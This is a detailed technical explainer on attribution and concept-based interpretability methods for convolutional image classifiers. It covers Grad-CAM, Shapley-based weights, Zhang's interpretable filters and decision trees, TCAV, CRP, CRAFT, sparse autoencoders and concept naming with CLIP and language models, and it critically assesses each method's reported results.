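The bias term can also absorb credit that belongs to a feature map. In the earlier example of a score that rises to 0.5 and then stays flat, every gradient is zero, so the whole 0.5 goes into the bias term and the feature map that produced it gets nothing. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) avoids this by averaging the gradients along a path from blank features to the actual ones. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the map's average activation of 1 gives the full score. This method also satisfies the dummy axiom, which says that a location that can't affect the output gets no credit. Grad-CAM can violate that axiom, as it did in the network with a blind spot.

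The path method comes from the same theory as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are feature maps and the winnings are the class score. The maps are added one at a time, and each map's share is the average amount it raises the score over every possible order. Suppose either of two maps alone gives a score of 6, and both together also give 6. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so Ablation-CAM would give both a weight of zero. Each map is added first in half of the orders, so the Shapley value gives each 3, and the shares add up to the score.

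With 512 maps there are $2^{512}$ possible teams, so nobody can compute the exact values this way. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, approximates them with a second-order Taylor expansion, which uses the slope of the score and also its curvature. If absent activations count as zero, such an expansion gives activation $a_i$ a share of

$$a_i \Big( \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i} - \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial a_i \, \partial a_j} \, a_j \Big) .$$

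The method, ShapleyCAM, bases its weights on a clear principle, and Cai reports that it works well on 12 networks. But its curvature correction is zero almost everywhere for VGG-16's raw class score, because ReLU and max pooling make that score piecewise linear. In the two-map example, if the score levels off at 6, the slope and curvature are both zero, so the approximation gives each map 0 instead of 3. Cai also proposes replacing the class score with a function based partly on softmax, which has curvature, but the weights then divide up that function instead of the class score.

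*Towards Better Explanations* (Jung, 2021) uses a different approximation, based on how activations differ from a reference. In the last convolutional layer, its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.980 (1 would mean identical proportions) to Shapley weights estimated by a slower method. The similarity fell to 0.879 two layers earlier. A good approximate division of the score therefore seems possible in the last layer, where people most often use heatmaps.

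Even an exact division among the filters would only produce statements such as "filter 217 contributed 3". The maps are then usually multiplied by their weights and added together, which leaves the viewer with a single 4 and three possible explanations again. Methods that name what each amount stands for need something more, such as filters that are each trained to respond to one part.

### Judging the pictures by their purpose

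Defenders of both pictures can reply that nobody designed them to show both what was seen and how much it counted. Grad-CAM is meant to locate evidence, and filter visualisation is meant to explore what a network has learned. Eshghi and colleagues say outright that a heatmap is only a compact view of which parts of an image a network used, not a complete explanation of the network. Sometimes that is enough, as when people learned that a network told huskies from wolves by the background and didn't need to know what percentage came from the snow.

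This reply is a fair defence of the tools, because Zhang and colleagues compared the two pictures with their own method on a task that neither picture was meant to perform. It is much less convincing as a defence of how people use the pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues called Grad-CAM's output "visual explanations" and named stripes and pointed ears as features that mattered for "tiger cat", which goes beyond location. A researcher who claims that a network recognised a bird by its blue feathers needs more evidence than a bright patch on the bird. Changing the colour of the feathers and measuring the score again would be a reasonable start.

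## How do decision trees and additive models put names and numbers on a prediction?

Dividing a class score among filters explains little if one filter responds to both the head and the leg of a cat, so Quanshi Zhang's group first changed the filters. They then used the new filters to build two kinds of explanation. One is a tree that groups photographs the network classifies for similar reasons, and the other is a second network that splits each score among named concepts.

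### Training a filter to respond to one part

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) adds a penalty called the filter loss to each filter in the last convolutional layers during training. The network trains on ordinary class labels, without annotations of object parts.

The filter loss compares each feature map with a set of templates. A map of $n$ by $n$ cells has $n^2$ positive templates, one for each cell where the part might be, and one negative template for images without the part. In the positive template for a given position, a cell that is $d$ horizontal and vertical steps away has the value

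$$t = \tau \cdot \max\!\Big(1 - \beta \frac{d}{n},\, -1\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive constant and $\beta$ is 4. On a 14 by 14 map, the value is $\tau$ at the centre, turns negative four steps away and reaches $-\tau$ at seven steps. Every cell of the negative template is $-\tau$.

The program scores how well a map matches a template by multiplying each activation by the template value at its cell and adding up the results. A map with a single activation of 4 scores $4\tau$ on the template centred there. A second activation of 4 at least seven steps away subtracts $4\tau$, so the map then scores no higher than a blank map on any positive template.

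The loss converts these matches into probabilities and rewards mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, between the feature map $x$ and the part's location $\mu$:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -\sum_{\mu} p(\mu) \sum_x p(x|\mu) \log \frac{p(x|\mu)}{p(x)} .$$

The formula counts "absent" as one of the locations. Zhang, Wu and Zhu rewrote the formula and showed that it pushes a filter to respond to only one class and in only one place per image. They assume that a shape which repeats across an object is a texture, not a part.

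The network also has a mask layer. For each image, this layer finds the strongest activation in a map, multiplies the map by the template centred there and sets negative results to zero. On a 14 by 14 map, at most 25 of the 196 cells remain above zero.

### How well the new filters work

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, tested the new filters on photographs in which people had marked the parts of animals. They counted how often a filter's active region overlapped its best-matching part with an intersection over union above 0.2. For networks that each recognised one of six animals, the average was 0.495 with ordinary VGG-16 filters and 0.770 with the new ones. A threshold on one new filter's strongest activation separated birds from random images with an average accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 72.1% for ordinary filters.

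It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the filter loss. If a filter always responds to the same part, its strongest activation should stay at a similar distance from landmarks such as the head. The variation in this distance, as a fraction of the image's diagonal, fell from 0.139 in the ordinary VGG-16 to 0.096 in the new one. It was 0.094 in a network with the mask layer but no filter loss, so on this measure the mask layer accounts for all of the improvement.

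The loss concentrated the activations. Before masking, 57% of the total activation fell inside the mask's area with the loss, compared with 37% without it. The mask deletes the remaining 43% before later layers can use it, so that activation has no effect on the score, but the filter has only partly learned to respond to one place.

Zhang and colleagues labelled the filters by hand and found that, in a network for cats, 55.8% responded to eyes and 32.7% to the nose and mouth. When a network wrongly reported an animal, these names helped them show which region each filter had wrongly matched to a body part.

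The new filters lowered accuracy in the simplest task, telling birds from random images. On CUB200, a collection of 11,800 bird photographs, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.91% to 96.51%, more than tripling the error rate. In a six-way choice between animals, accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training make the rest easier to learn.

That gain may not extend to many classes, because each filter belongs to only one. In a layer of 512 filters, at least 488 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have no filter of their own. The 2019 paper lists this limit and two others: the method assumes one object per image, and it can't represent textures. A network that recognises a bird by the colour and pattern of its feathers would have to learn to recognise it another way before this method could explain the network's decision.

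### From filters to parts

*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* starts with networks of this kind, each trained to distinguish one animal from random images. Zhang and colleagues named every filter in the last convolutional layer after an animal part. They chose the names by hand for one dataset and used the nearest part from a fixed list for the other two. For CUB200, the list contained only the breast, forehead, nape and tail, so a filter that responded to a wing would have received one of those names. Some filters also respond to regions with no ordinary name, such as the area where the torso joins the tail.

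The next step is to give each filter an amount. The layers above the feature maps are piecewise linear, so for any one photograph the class score is exactly

$$y = \sum_{i,j,k} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b ,$$

where $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the score with respect to activation $A^k_{ij}$, and $b$ is whatever remains. To get one number per filter, Zhang and colleagues average the gradients over each map and add up its activations. Apart from scaling, the average is Grad-CAM's channel weight, so filter $k$ contributes

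$$\alpha_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} .$$

The tree method can add up the filters' contributions for each part because it keeps the filters separate, whereas Grad-CAM adds the weighted maps together. If two filters named "breast" contribute 3 and 1, and one named "tail" contributes −1, the total is 4 for the breast and −1 for the tail.

The pie charts in the paper don't show whether a part counted for or against the bird. They divide the absolute value of each part's contribution by the total of the absolute values, so the breast would get 80% and the tail 20%, even though the tail's contribution was negative.

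The averaging also brings back a weakness of Grad-CAM, because the average gradient over the map may be quite different from the gradient where the filter activates. Zhang and colleagues justify averaging by noting that each of their filters has only one peak, but that is a reason to use the gradient at the peak. If a filter's only activation is 4, at a cell where the gradient is 3, the filter contributes 12, but the method gives 2 if the average gradient is 0.5.

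### Merging the reasons into a tree

Every photograph now has its own list of weights, one per filter. The tree combines similar lists:

1. Create a leaf for each training photograph of the animal, containing that photograph's weights, and attach all the leaves to a root.
2. For each pair of nodes directly below the root, find the weights that best fit the photographs in both. Keep only the filters needed to predict the network's scores for them.
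3. Merge the pair that most improves the tree, relative to the number of photographs involved. The two old nodes become children of the new one.
4. Repeat until no merger improves the tree.

A good tree separates the animal from other images and has few nodes directly below the root. With the settings in the paper, the quantity to maximise is, apart from a constant,

$$\log E = \sum_{i} \log P(x_i) - |V| ,$$

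where $|V|$ is the number of nodes directly below the root. $P(x_i)$ is high when the tree gives photograph $i$ of the animal a high score compared with all the other images. Each merger removes one node, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the sum of the logarithms by less than 1.

To explain a new photograph, the program computes the photograph's gradients in the CNN, starts at the root of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child with the most similar weights. A more familiar decision tree would use a series of yes-or-no questions instead. A reader can stop at any level. Nodes near the top contain reasons that many photographs share, such as a typical mixture of breast and nape, and the reasons apply to fewer photographs further down.

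These are the results for VGG-16 on CUB200. The root is the first layer of the tree.

| | 2nd layer | 10th layer | 100th layer | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 5 | 64 | 430 | – |
| Mean error in part contributions | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.009 | – |
| Fit to filter contributions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy (CNN: 96.5%) | 91.5% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 85.3% |

The errors for parts are the most encouraging result. Zhang and colleagues measured a part's true contribution by removing the activations of all the part's filters and recording how far the score fell, which tests the explanation against a change in the network. An error of 0.013 is 1.3% of the average score, but the paper's formula averages signed differences, so overestimates for some photographs can cancel underestimates for others.

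The fit is much worse for individual filters than for parts. It is measured as the overlap between the contributions given by a node and those computed from the photograph's own gradients, where 1 is a perfect match. At the second layer, VGG-16 scored between 0.21 and 0.23 on all three datasets, and the other three networks scored 0.33 to 0.47. Parts may fit better because each one combines many filters, whose errors partly cancel. A figure for the breast is therefore more reliable than one for a single filter, such as the 2.32% that Zhang and colleagues gave for a head filter.

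The fit at the leaves is perfect by construction, because a leaf contains its own photograph's weights and the "true" contributions come from those same weights. It would be 1.00 even if averaging the gradients had distorted every weight. Accuracy is lowest at the leaves because each leaf describes one photograph of a bird, and the method does little to model images without birds.

A reader who wants a short explanation has to accept the tree's second layer, which makes errors on 8.5% of images, compared with 3.5% for the retrained CNN and 1.1% for the ordinary VGG-16. The short explanation therefore describes a model with nearly eight times the error rate of VGG-16, the network most people would want to use. A reader who wants the exact contributions for one photograph doesn't need the tree, because a single backward pass supplies them. The tree's main advantage is that it reduces thousands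 of photographs to about five typical sets of reasons. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as approximate.

### A second network that assigns the weights

Chen and colleagues wanted to explain a CNN without making it less accurate. Their method leaves the CNN as it is and trains a second network, the explainer, to express its score as a sum:

$$\hat{y} \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i(I)\, y_i .$$

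Here $y_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ in image $I$, $\alpha_i(I)$ is the weight the explainer gives it, and their product is the concept's contribution. The weights change from image to image. The explainer learns by matching the CNN's scores, including the wrong ones, so it needs no labels.

The main experiment used the part filters of the retrained animal networks as concepts, so the CNN had already lost accuracy through retraining. For one picture of a bird, the published report attributes 47.4% of the score to the torso, 17.8% to the head, 15.1% to the joint between them and smaller shares to three other regions.

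Matching the score doesn't determine these shares. Suppose the score is 6 and two concepts have strengths of 2 and 3. Weights of 3 and 0 give the right total, but so do 0 and 2, or 1.5 and 1. With 512 filters there are many more possibilities. Chen and colleagues found that the explainer tended to rely on very few filters and ignore most of the strongly active ones.

Chen and colleagues countered this with a prior loss, which penalises the explainer when the proportions of its weights differ from those of rough weights computed in advance. The rough weight for a filter is the sum of the gradients over its map, which is again Grad-CAM's channel weight apart from scale. The penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of passes through the training data, so it mainly affects the early stages. In the supplement to their preprint, they call the tree method's reliance on gradients "quite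 problematic" for single images, but gradients also guide their own explainer towards one of the many possible answers.

The prior loss did spread the contributions more evenly. For VGG-16, the average entropy of the contributions rose from 4.39 to 5.93. If these figures use natural logarithms, the explainer went from using the equivalent of about 80 equally important filters to using about 380. An even spread isn't necessarily more accurate, since a network might really depend on a few filters. The errors for individual parts, which Chen and colleagues reported only for dogs, are better evidence:

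| | No prior loss | Prior loss, strength 10 | Prior loss, strength 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.399 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Mouth and nose | 0.267 | 0.140 | 0.153 |
| Ear | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Torso | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| Leg | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| Average | 0.164 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

Only the version published at the ICCV 2019 conference includes the column for strength 10. The preprint gave an average error of 0.089 and stated that every explainer used a strength of 10, but in the published table 0.089 is the average for a strength of 25. At the standard setting of 10, the average error was 0.100, and the errors for the torso and legs were slightly larger than without the prior loss. The improvement is still large for the eyes, mouth and nose, where the errors had been greatest. Even the best result for the eyes has an average error of 18% of the typical score.

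### What counts as the right answer

Chen and colleagues found the true contributions in the table by removing each part's filters, recording how far the score fell, and rescaling the falls so that they added up to the score. This assumes that the parts make additive contributions. Suppose a dog's eyes and ears would each be enough for a score near 10. Removing the eyes might lower the score by 0.2 and removing the ears by 0.1. Rescaling turns these into contributions of 6.7 and 3.3, although the score would barely change without either part as long as the other remained.

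The published paper also scores the contributions of individual filters, and the explainer with the prior loss does much better than the one without it. But a better score was almost guaranteed, because the test builds its "true" contributions from the rough gradient weights, and the prior loss pushes the explainer towards those same weights. A more informative test would have compared the rough weights alone with the effects of removing filters, to show whether the explainer adds anything to them. The paper's tables compare the explainer only with a version that lacks the prior loss.

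Agreement between the explainer and the CNN is weak evidence too. With VGG-16, the explainer classified 95.6% of images correctly and the CNN 95.4%. But the explainer is a 152-layer ResNet that can set different weights for every image. A single irrelevant concept with a strength of 2 could reproduce a score of 6 if the explainer gave it a weight of 3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer is itself a black box, but consider the explanation transparent because it is a sum. Anyone can check that sum, but how the explainer arrives at the weights is as hidden as how the original CNN arrives at its score.

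In the animal experiment, Chen and colleagues set negative rough weights to zero and allowed the explainer to produce only positive ones, because they thought that detecting a part should always support the prediction of that animal. The paper's charts therefore could not show any part counting against the prediction.

In a second experiment, a VGG-16 estimated 40 attributes of faces, and the explainer used 39 of them to account for the remaining one, such as "attractive". In one case, the absence of a goatee raised the score for "attractive". This experiment allowed negative contributions, but the concepts were other outputs of the same network. The network calculates "attractive" and "goatee" from shared features, not one from the other, so the bar for "goatee" may show only that the two outputs tend to vary together.

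The list of concepts was also incomplete. The explainer's accuracy for "attractive" was 76.8%, and the CNN's was 81.5%. Chen and colleagues treat such gaps as a measure of what the chosen concepts can't explain. But a missing concept doesn't always leave a gap, because the explainer can assign the missing concept's share of the score to a concept on the list.

### Residual networks and later work

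Neither method had been tested on explaining a ResNet. A ResNet's shortcut connections add earlier feature maps to later ones, so a single map contains patterns from several filters, and the filter loss doesn't work well on such maps. This is a serious restriction because most CNNs designed after 2015 have shortcut connections, including the EfficientNet in the colonoscopy study.

Shen, Wei and colleagues, with Zhang as corresponding author, replaced the templates with a different loss in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They point out that the earlier filters could represent only parts that fit a ball-like area, which follows from the shape of the templates. They also accept Fong and Vedaldi's finding that networks usually represent a concept with several filters together.

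The new loss therefore sorts the filters into groups. The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps across the training images, plus 1 to keep it from being negative. If $W_k$ is the total similarity among the filters in group $k$, and $T_k$ is their total similarity to all the filters in the layer, the loss is

$$-\sum_k \frac{W_k}{T_k} .$$

The loss is low when each filter resembles the others in its group and differs from the rest. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and regrouping the filters. The formula does not require a compact shape, so a group can represent a region such as the sky as well as a bird's head.

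Shen and colleagues applied this to ResNets and DenseNets as well as VGG networks, which removes the restriction on shortcut connections. Someone still has to retrain the network, choose the number of groups (5 for most of the animal networks and 16 for one set of faces) and name what each group represents. The loss doesn't divide the class score among the groups, so dividing it would take a further step like those in the two earlier methods.

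By 2026, researchers could get features that each had a single meaning without retraining the model. The studies by Colin and colleagues and by Zhou, Luo and colleagues used a second network to separate the features of a finished model. The original model keeps its accuracy, as Chen and colleagues wanted. This approach doesn't require a list of concepts in advance, but the features it produces have no names.

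## How do newer concept methods combine location with meaning?

Zhang's group retrained the network's filters or added a second network to choose the weights. Other researchers have kept the original network and tried to combine heatmaps with filter visualisations, so that each highlighted region comes with a concept and a measure of how much that concept contributed to the decision.

### Names for Grad-CAM's channel weights

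The most direct approach is to name the filters whose weights Grad-CAM already computes. Selvaraju and colleagues did this in the 2019 journal version of their paper. They used Network Dissection, which matches filters to labelled concepts, to name the last-layer filters of a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes. For each photograph, they listed the names of the five filters with the highest channel weights for the predicted class and the five with the lowest.

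For a photograph of a bookshop, filters with names such as "book" and "shelf" had the highest weights, and "sky", "road", "water" and "car" had the lowest. The network mislabelled another photograph "rope bridge" although it contained no rope. The list of filters for that photograph included "water" and "bridge", which makes the mistake easier to understand. In a third photograph, the heatmap marked a door, but the list included no filter named "door" because the door filters were below the overlap threshold for being named.

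These lists rank filters by weight alone, regardless of how active each filter was. Suppose the "sky" filter has a weight of −2 but no activation anywhere in the bookshop photograph. It doesn't lower the score, but it still appears in the explanation. Ranking by weight times activation, as Zhou, Bau and colleagues did, would remove it. The names also apply to the whole photograph, so a viewer who sees one heatmap and ten names can't tell which bright area was the shelf.

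### A picture and a heatmap for every channel

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) keeps the channels separate. Its interface multiplies activations by gradients to estimate how much each channel in a hidden layer of GoogLeNet contributed to a class score. It shows the most important channels as synthetic pictures, and pointing at one brings up a heatmap of where that channel was active. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a viewer can see that a channel for floppy ears raised the score for that breed, and where the ears are.

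Olah and colleagues deliberately chose pictures over words. GoogLeNet has several channels for floppy ears, which differ in how droopy and long the ears are and in what surrounds them, and the label "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Other patterns have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. The viewer therefore has to interpret each picture. In tests since then, people have done better with real photographs than with synthetic pictures, and the interface could use photographs just as easily.

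A layer has hundreds of channels, too many to inspect individually, so the article combines channels and positions that are active together into a few groups. The designer must choose what the groups preserve: the activations (what the network detected), the gradients (what would change the output) or the contributions (what caused the output). Each choice can give different groups. The program computes the groups separately for each image, so a group in one image has no fixed counterpart in another.

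Olah and colleagues call their interfaces speculative and demonstrate them without measuring how well they work. They consider contributions between neighbouring layers reliable because the step from one layer to the next is almost linear. For contributions between distant layers, they rely on their experience that the results seem consistent. They also found channels that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so a single picture of such a channel would mislead.

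### Starting from a concept: TCAV

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) begins with a concept that a person chooses, such as stripes, and measures how sensitive a class score is to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define the concept by example. To find out whether stripes matter to "zebra", an analyst does the following:

1. Collect photographs of striped things, perhaps 30 of them, and a set of random photographs.
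2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector, $v$.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the class score rises as the activations move in that direction.

The result of step 4 is a directional derivative,

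$$D(x) = \nabla S_c(x) \cdot v ,$$

where $\nabla S_c(x)$ is the list of gradients of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. With only two activations, gradients of 3 and −1 and a vector of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. Moving the activations by 0.1 towards "striped" would raise the score by about 0.1. The TCAV score for the class is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.

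This share does not measure how large the sensitivities are. A concept scores 1 whether its sensitivity in every photograph is 0.001 or 10. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that includes size, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the sensitivities. The share is even less informative in the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in global average pooling. The gradients there are the same for every image, so every zebra photograph has the same sensitivity, and the TCAV score for a given vector can only be 0 or 1.

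Sensitivity is also different from contribution. The score for "fire engine" may be sensitive to red even in a black-and-white photograph, where redness contributed nothing. Kim and colleagues present TCAV as a way to answer questions about a class, and it is better suited to that than to explaining one decision. In two widely used networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

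The vectors can also expose bias in the examples used to build them. Kim and colleagues built a vector for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it, and the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by similarity to a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. In Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study, TCAV led people to reject the faulty network only when someone had warned them about false cues. It also produces no map, so it gives no information about location.

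### One heatmap for each channel: concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from the channels again. Their method, CRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and passes it down the network in portions. If input $i$ supplies $z_{ij}$ of the total input $z_j$ to unit $j$, it receives the same proportion of that unit's relevance:

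$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j .$$

A unit with a relevance of 6 that received 4 from one input and 8 from another passes 2 to the first and 4 to the second. By the time LRP reaches the pixels, it has mixed the portions from all the channels into a single heatmap.

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) prevents the relevance of different channels from mixing in one heatmap. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, then propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. This produces a heatmap for that channel alone, and the sum of the heatmap's values is the channel's contribution. CRP repeats this for the channels with the largest contributions.

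CRP shows what a channel means by displaying real photographs in which the channel was most relevant to a class, with everything except the relevant parts hidden. These may differ from the photographs that activated the channel most. In one example, an ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a safe marked a horizontal band containing a watermark. The photographs that most activated the filters in that band suggested that the filters detect white strokes, but the photographs chosen by relevance showed that the network mainly used them for written characters.

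One of those filters also supported the classes "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose training photographs often contain similar watermarks. But it also had legitimate uses in recognising a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant filters in the watermark region to zero, one after another, and concluded that the watermark helped the network but didn't decide the classification.

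CRP can also distinguish filters that look interchangeable. Four filters in one VGG-16 respond to buttons or keys and have partly similar activation maps. Photographs chosen by activation would show buttons for all four. According to CRP, the two filters for round buttons raised the score for "remote control" and lowered it for "laptop", while a filter for keyboard layouts did the opposite.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could tell if a network relied on a thick black border around an image. They trained one network that did and one that didn't, then showed participants explanations of both on images with the border:

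| | Recognised that the border mattered | Recognised that it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example photographs | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients, a pixel-level method | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

This is a large advantage over Grad-CAM, but participants knew which cue to look for, and that cue, a border, is defined mostly by its location. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether CRP helps people discover a property such as colour or texture. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the methods, and those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident despite doing worst.

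### Following one photograph through CRAFT

Since single channels often don't match single concepts, CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability) finds combinations of channels. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. The ordinary heatmap beside it, made with RISE, marks an important region but doesn't show why that region suggested a shovel.

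CRAFT first collects photographs that the network classifies as "shovel", whether or not the answer is right. It cuts them into crops, enlarges each crop to the normal input size and runs it through the network up to a chosen layer. Averaging each feature map gives one list of activations per crop, and the lists together form a table, $A$. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

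$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf T}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0 .$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, stored as a combination of channels, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Because $U$ and $W$ contain no negative numbers, concepts can only add to each other. A person learns what a concept means by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. Fel and colleagues also show synthetic pictures of the concepts, made by activation maximisation.

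For the moon photograph, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reproduce the network's activations. To rank the concepts, it multiplies their amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records how much the output varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variation that involves the concept, alone or in combination with others. Finally, CRAFT calculates how the amount of each concept depends on the pixels and draws a separate heatmap for each. Grad-CAM can be used for this last step, with the amount of a concept in place of the class score.

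Fel and colleagues called the two most influential concepts "dirt" and "ski pants". Each concept's map marked the corresponding part of the moon photograph. Photographs of shovels often show dirt, or people in ski pants clearing snow. The training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers, so the network treated them as ski pants, the closest match from its training.

A single Grad-CAM map could also have marked the ground and the trousers. CRAFT also identifies them as separate pieces of evidence, and indicates which mattered more across the class and what the network associated them with in other photographs. This is a much better hypothesis than "the network looked at the lower half of the picture". Researchers could test it by covering the trousers or replacing the ground and measuring the "shovel" score again.

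A concept may still look muddled, because late layers tend to merge things that belong to the same class. CRAFT can then split it into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops with the most of that concept and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues asked volunteers to find the odd one out among five crops, four of which shared a concept, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. People without a background in computer vision were right 61.1% of the time for the original concepts and 67.0% for the sub-concepts. Experts scored 70.2% and 74.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

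Fel and colleagues also repeated the experiment by Colin and colleagues in which people study explanations and then predict a network's answers to new images. The figures are averages over its three rounds:

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| CRAFT, concepts without maps | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
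| CRAFT, concepts with maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Combining location with meaning helped with the huskies and wolves, where adding the maps raised accuracy by almost ten points. With the foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did no better than people who saw none. Colin and colleagues had suggested that heatmaps fail on the foxes because people need to know what the network is detecting as well as where, and CRAFT was meant to show both. Either CRAFT's concepts for the foxes missed the features that mattered, or people couldn't use them.

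### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT extracts a small set of concepts for one class. A sparse autoencoder can look for thousands of features across all classes at once. It is a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations while using as few of its own units as possible. For a list of activations $a$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ea + b), \qquad a \approx Dz ,$$

and its training minimises

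$$\lVert a - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The second term penalises activity, so most of the features in $z$ should be zero for any one image. Each column of $D$ describes the combination of channels for one feature. As with CRAFT, a feature can involve many channels, and a channel can contribute to many features.

Researchers can visualise a feature with the same methods they use for a filter. The ratings collected by Zhou, Luo and colleagues and the clicking test by Colin and colleagues both suggest that features extracted by a second network are often understandable. Neither study measured how much a feature contributed to a classification, so they improve on filter visualisation but don't replace Grad-CAM's part of the explanation.

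### Names from language models

Models that relate images to text can name the concepts that filters respond to. One method, CLIP-Dissect, runs a large collection of images through a classifier and looks for the word whose CLIP scores across the collection best match a filter's activations. This names the filter without human labels, but it assumes that each filter corresponds to one concept.

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) trains a small extra network to translate the classifier's activations into CLIP's numerical description of the same image. It can then score any word, such as "feather", by comparing CLIP's description of the word with the translated activations. It applies Grad-CAM to this score instead of the class score, so the heatmap marks where the activations support "feather". To estimate how much the concept contributes to the classification, it masks one by one the channels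 most important to the word and records how far the class probability falls.

Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the regions with outlines drawn by people, on a scale where a random region scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. They counted anything above 0.5 as a hit. With a ResNet-50, the method's first-choice region was a hit for 14.9% of the labelled concepts in the test images, compared with 10.5% for CLIP-Dissect. An ImageNet classifier may never have learned some of those concepts, but with so few hits, most of the maps still don't reliably show where the named thing is.

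Kuroki and Yamasaki could not measure the contributions in the same way because nobody knows the correct values. Their best evidence comes from a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, that the network had classified as a goldfinch. CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the score for "indigo bunting". When they covered the yellow regions, the network classified the bird correctly. Covering a region also removes its texture and shape, so recolouring it would have been a stricter test of whether the colour caused the error.

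*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also automates the choice of concepts. GPT-4o proposes attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model finds them in photographs. ConEx computes a direction for each concept by averaging the activations for 100 segments that show it and subtracting the average for 100 that show other concepts. It uses this direction in place of Grad-CAM's channel weights to make a map, multiplies the map by relevance from LRP, and weights the result by how much the class probability falls when it blanks out the concept's region.

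Elisha and colleagues tested the combined map by revealing the pixels of an image in order of importance and averaging the class probability over the steps. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ConEx scored 59.1 and Grad-CAM 54.8. The score measures whether the map puts the important pixels first. It can't show whether the concept names are right, because replacing "yellow beak" with "curved beak" would leave it unchanged.

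In a study, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching set of examples from five. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx and 58.5% with an earlier automatic method called ACE. But a person can match a highlighted beak to pictures of other beaks without learning anything about the network, so this is mainly evidence that the concepts are coherent.

### Who chooses the names?

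The person or model that names the concepts limits what an explanation can contain. CRP and CRAFT find their channels or concepts in the network's activations, and people name them afterwards. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that labels such as "red spot" and "black eyes" rest on their "subjective understanding" of the examples. Another person might label the same photographs "round red patch", which would lead a reader to expect a different response to a bird with a red stripe. Readers can still check the labels against the example photographs.

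ConEx starts with concept names proposed by a language model, which makes its explanations easier to read but limits the concepts it can find. A language model asked to describe a safe is unlikely to propose "watermark". ConEx also keeps only concepts that cover the object well enough, which favours parts of the object over its surroundings. If a network recognises wolves by snow, ConEx might therefore cite ears and fur instead. CRAFT and CRP can find such cues because they derive concepts from whatever the network responds to, as CRP did with the watermark. Elisha and colleagues also warn that social biases in the models supplying the concepts could carry over into the explanations.

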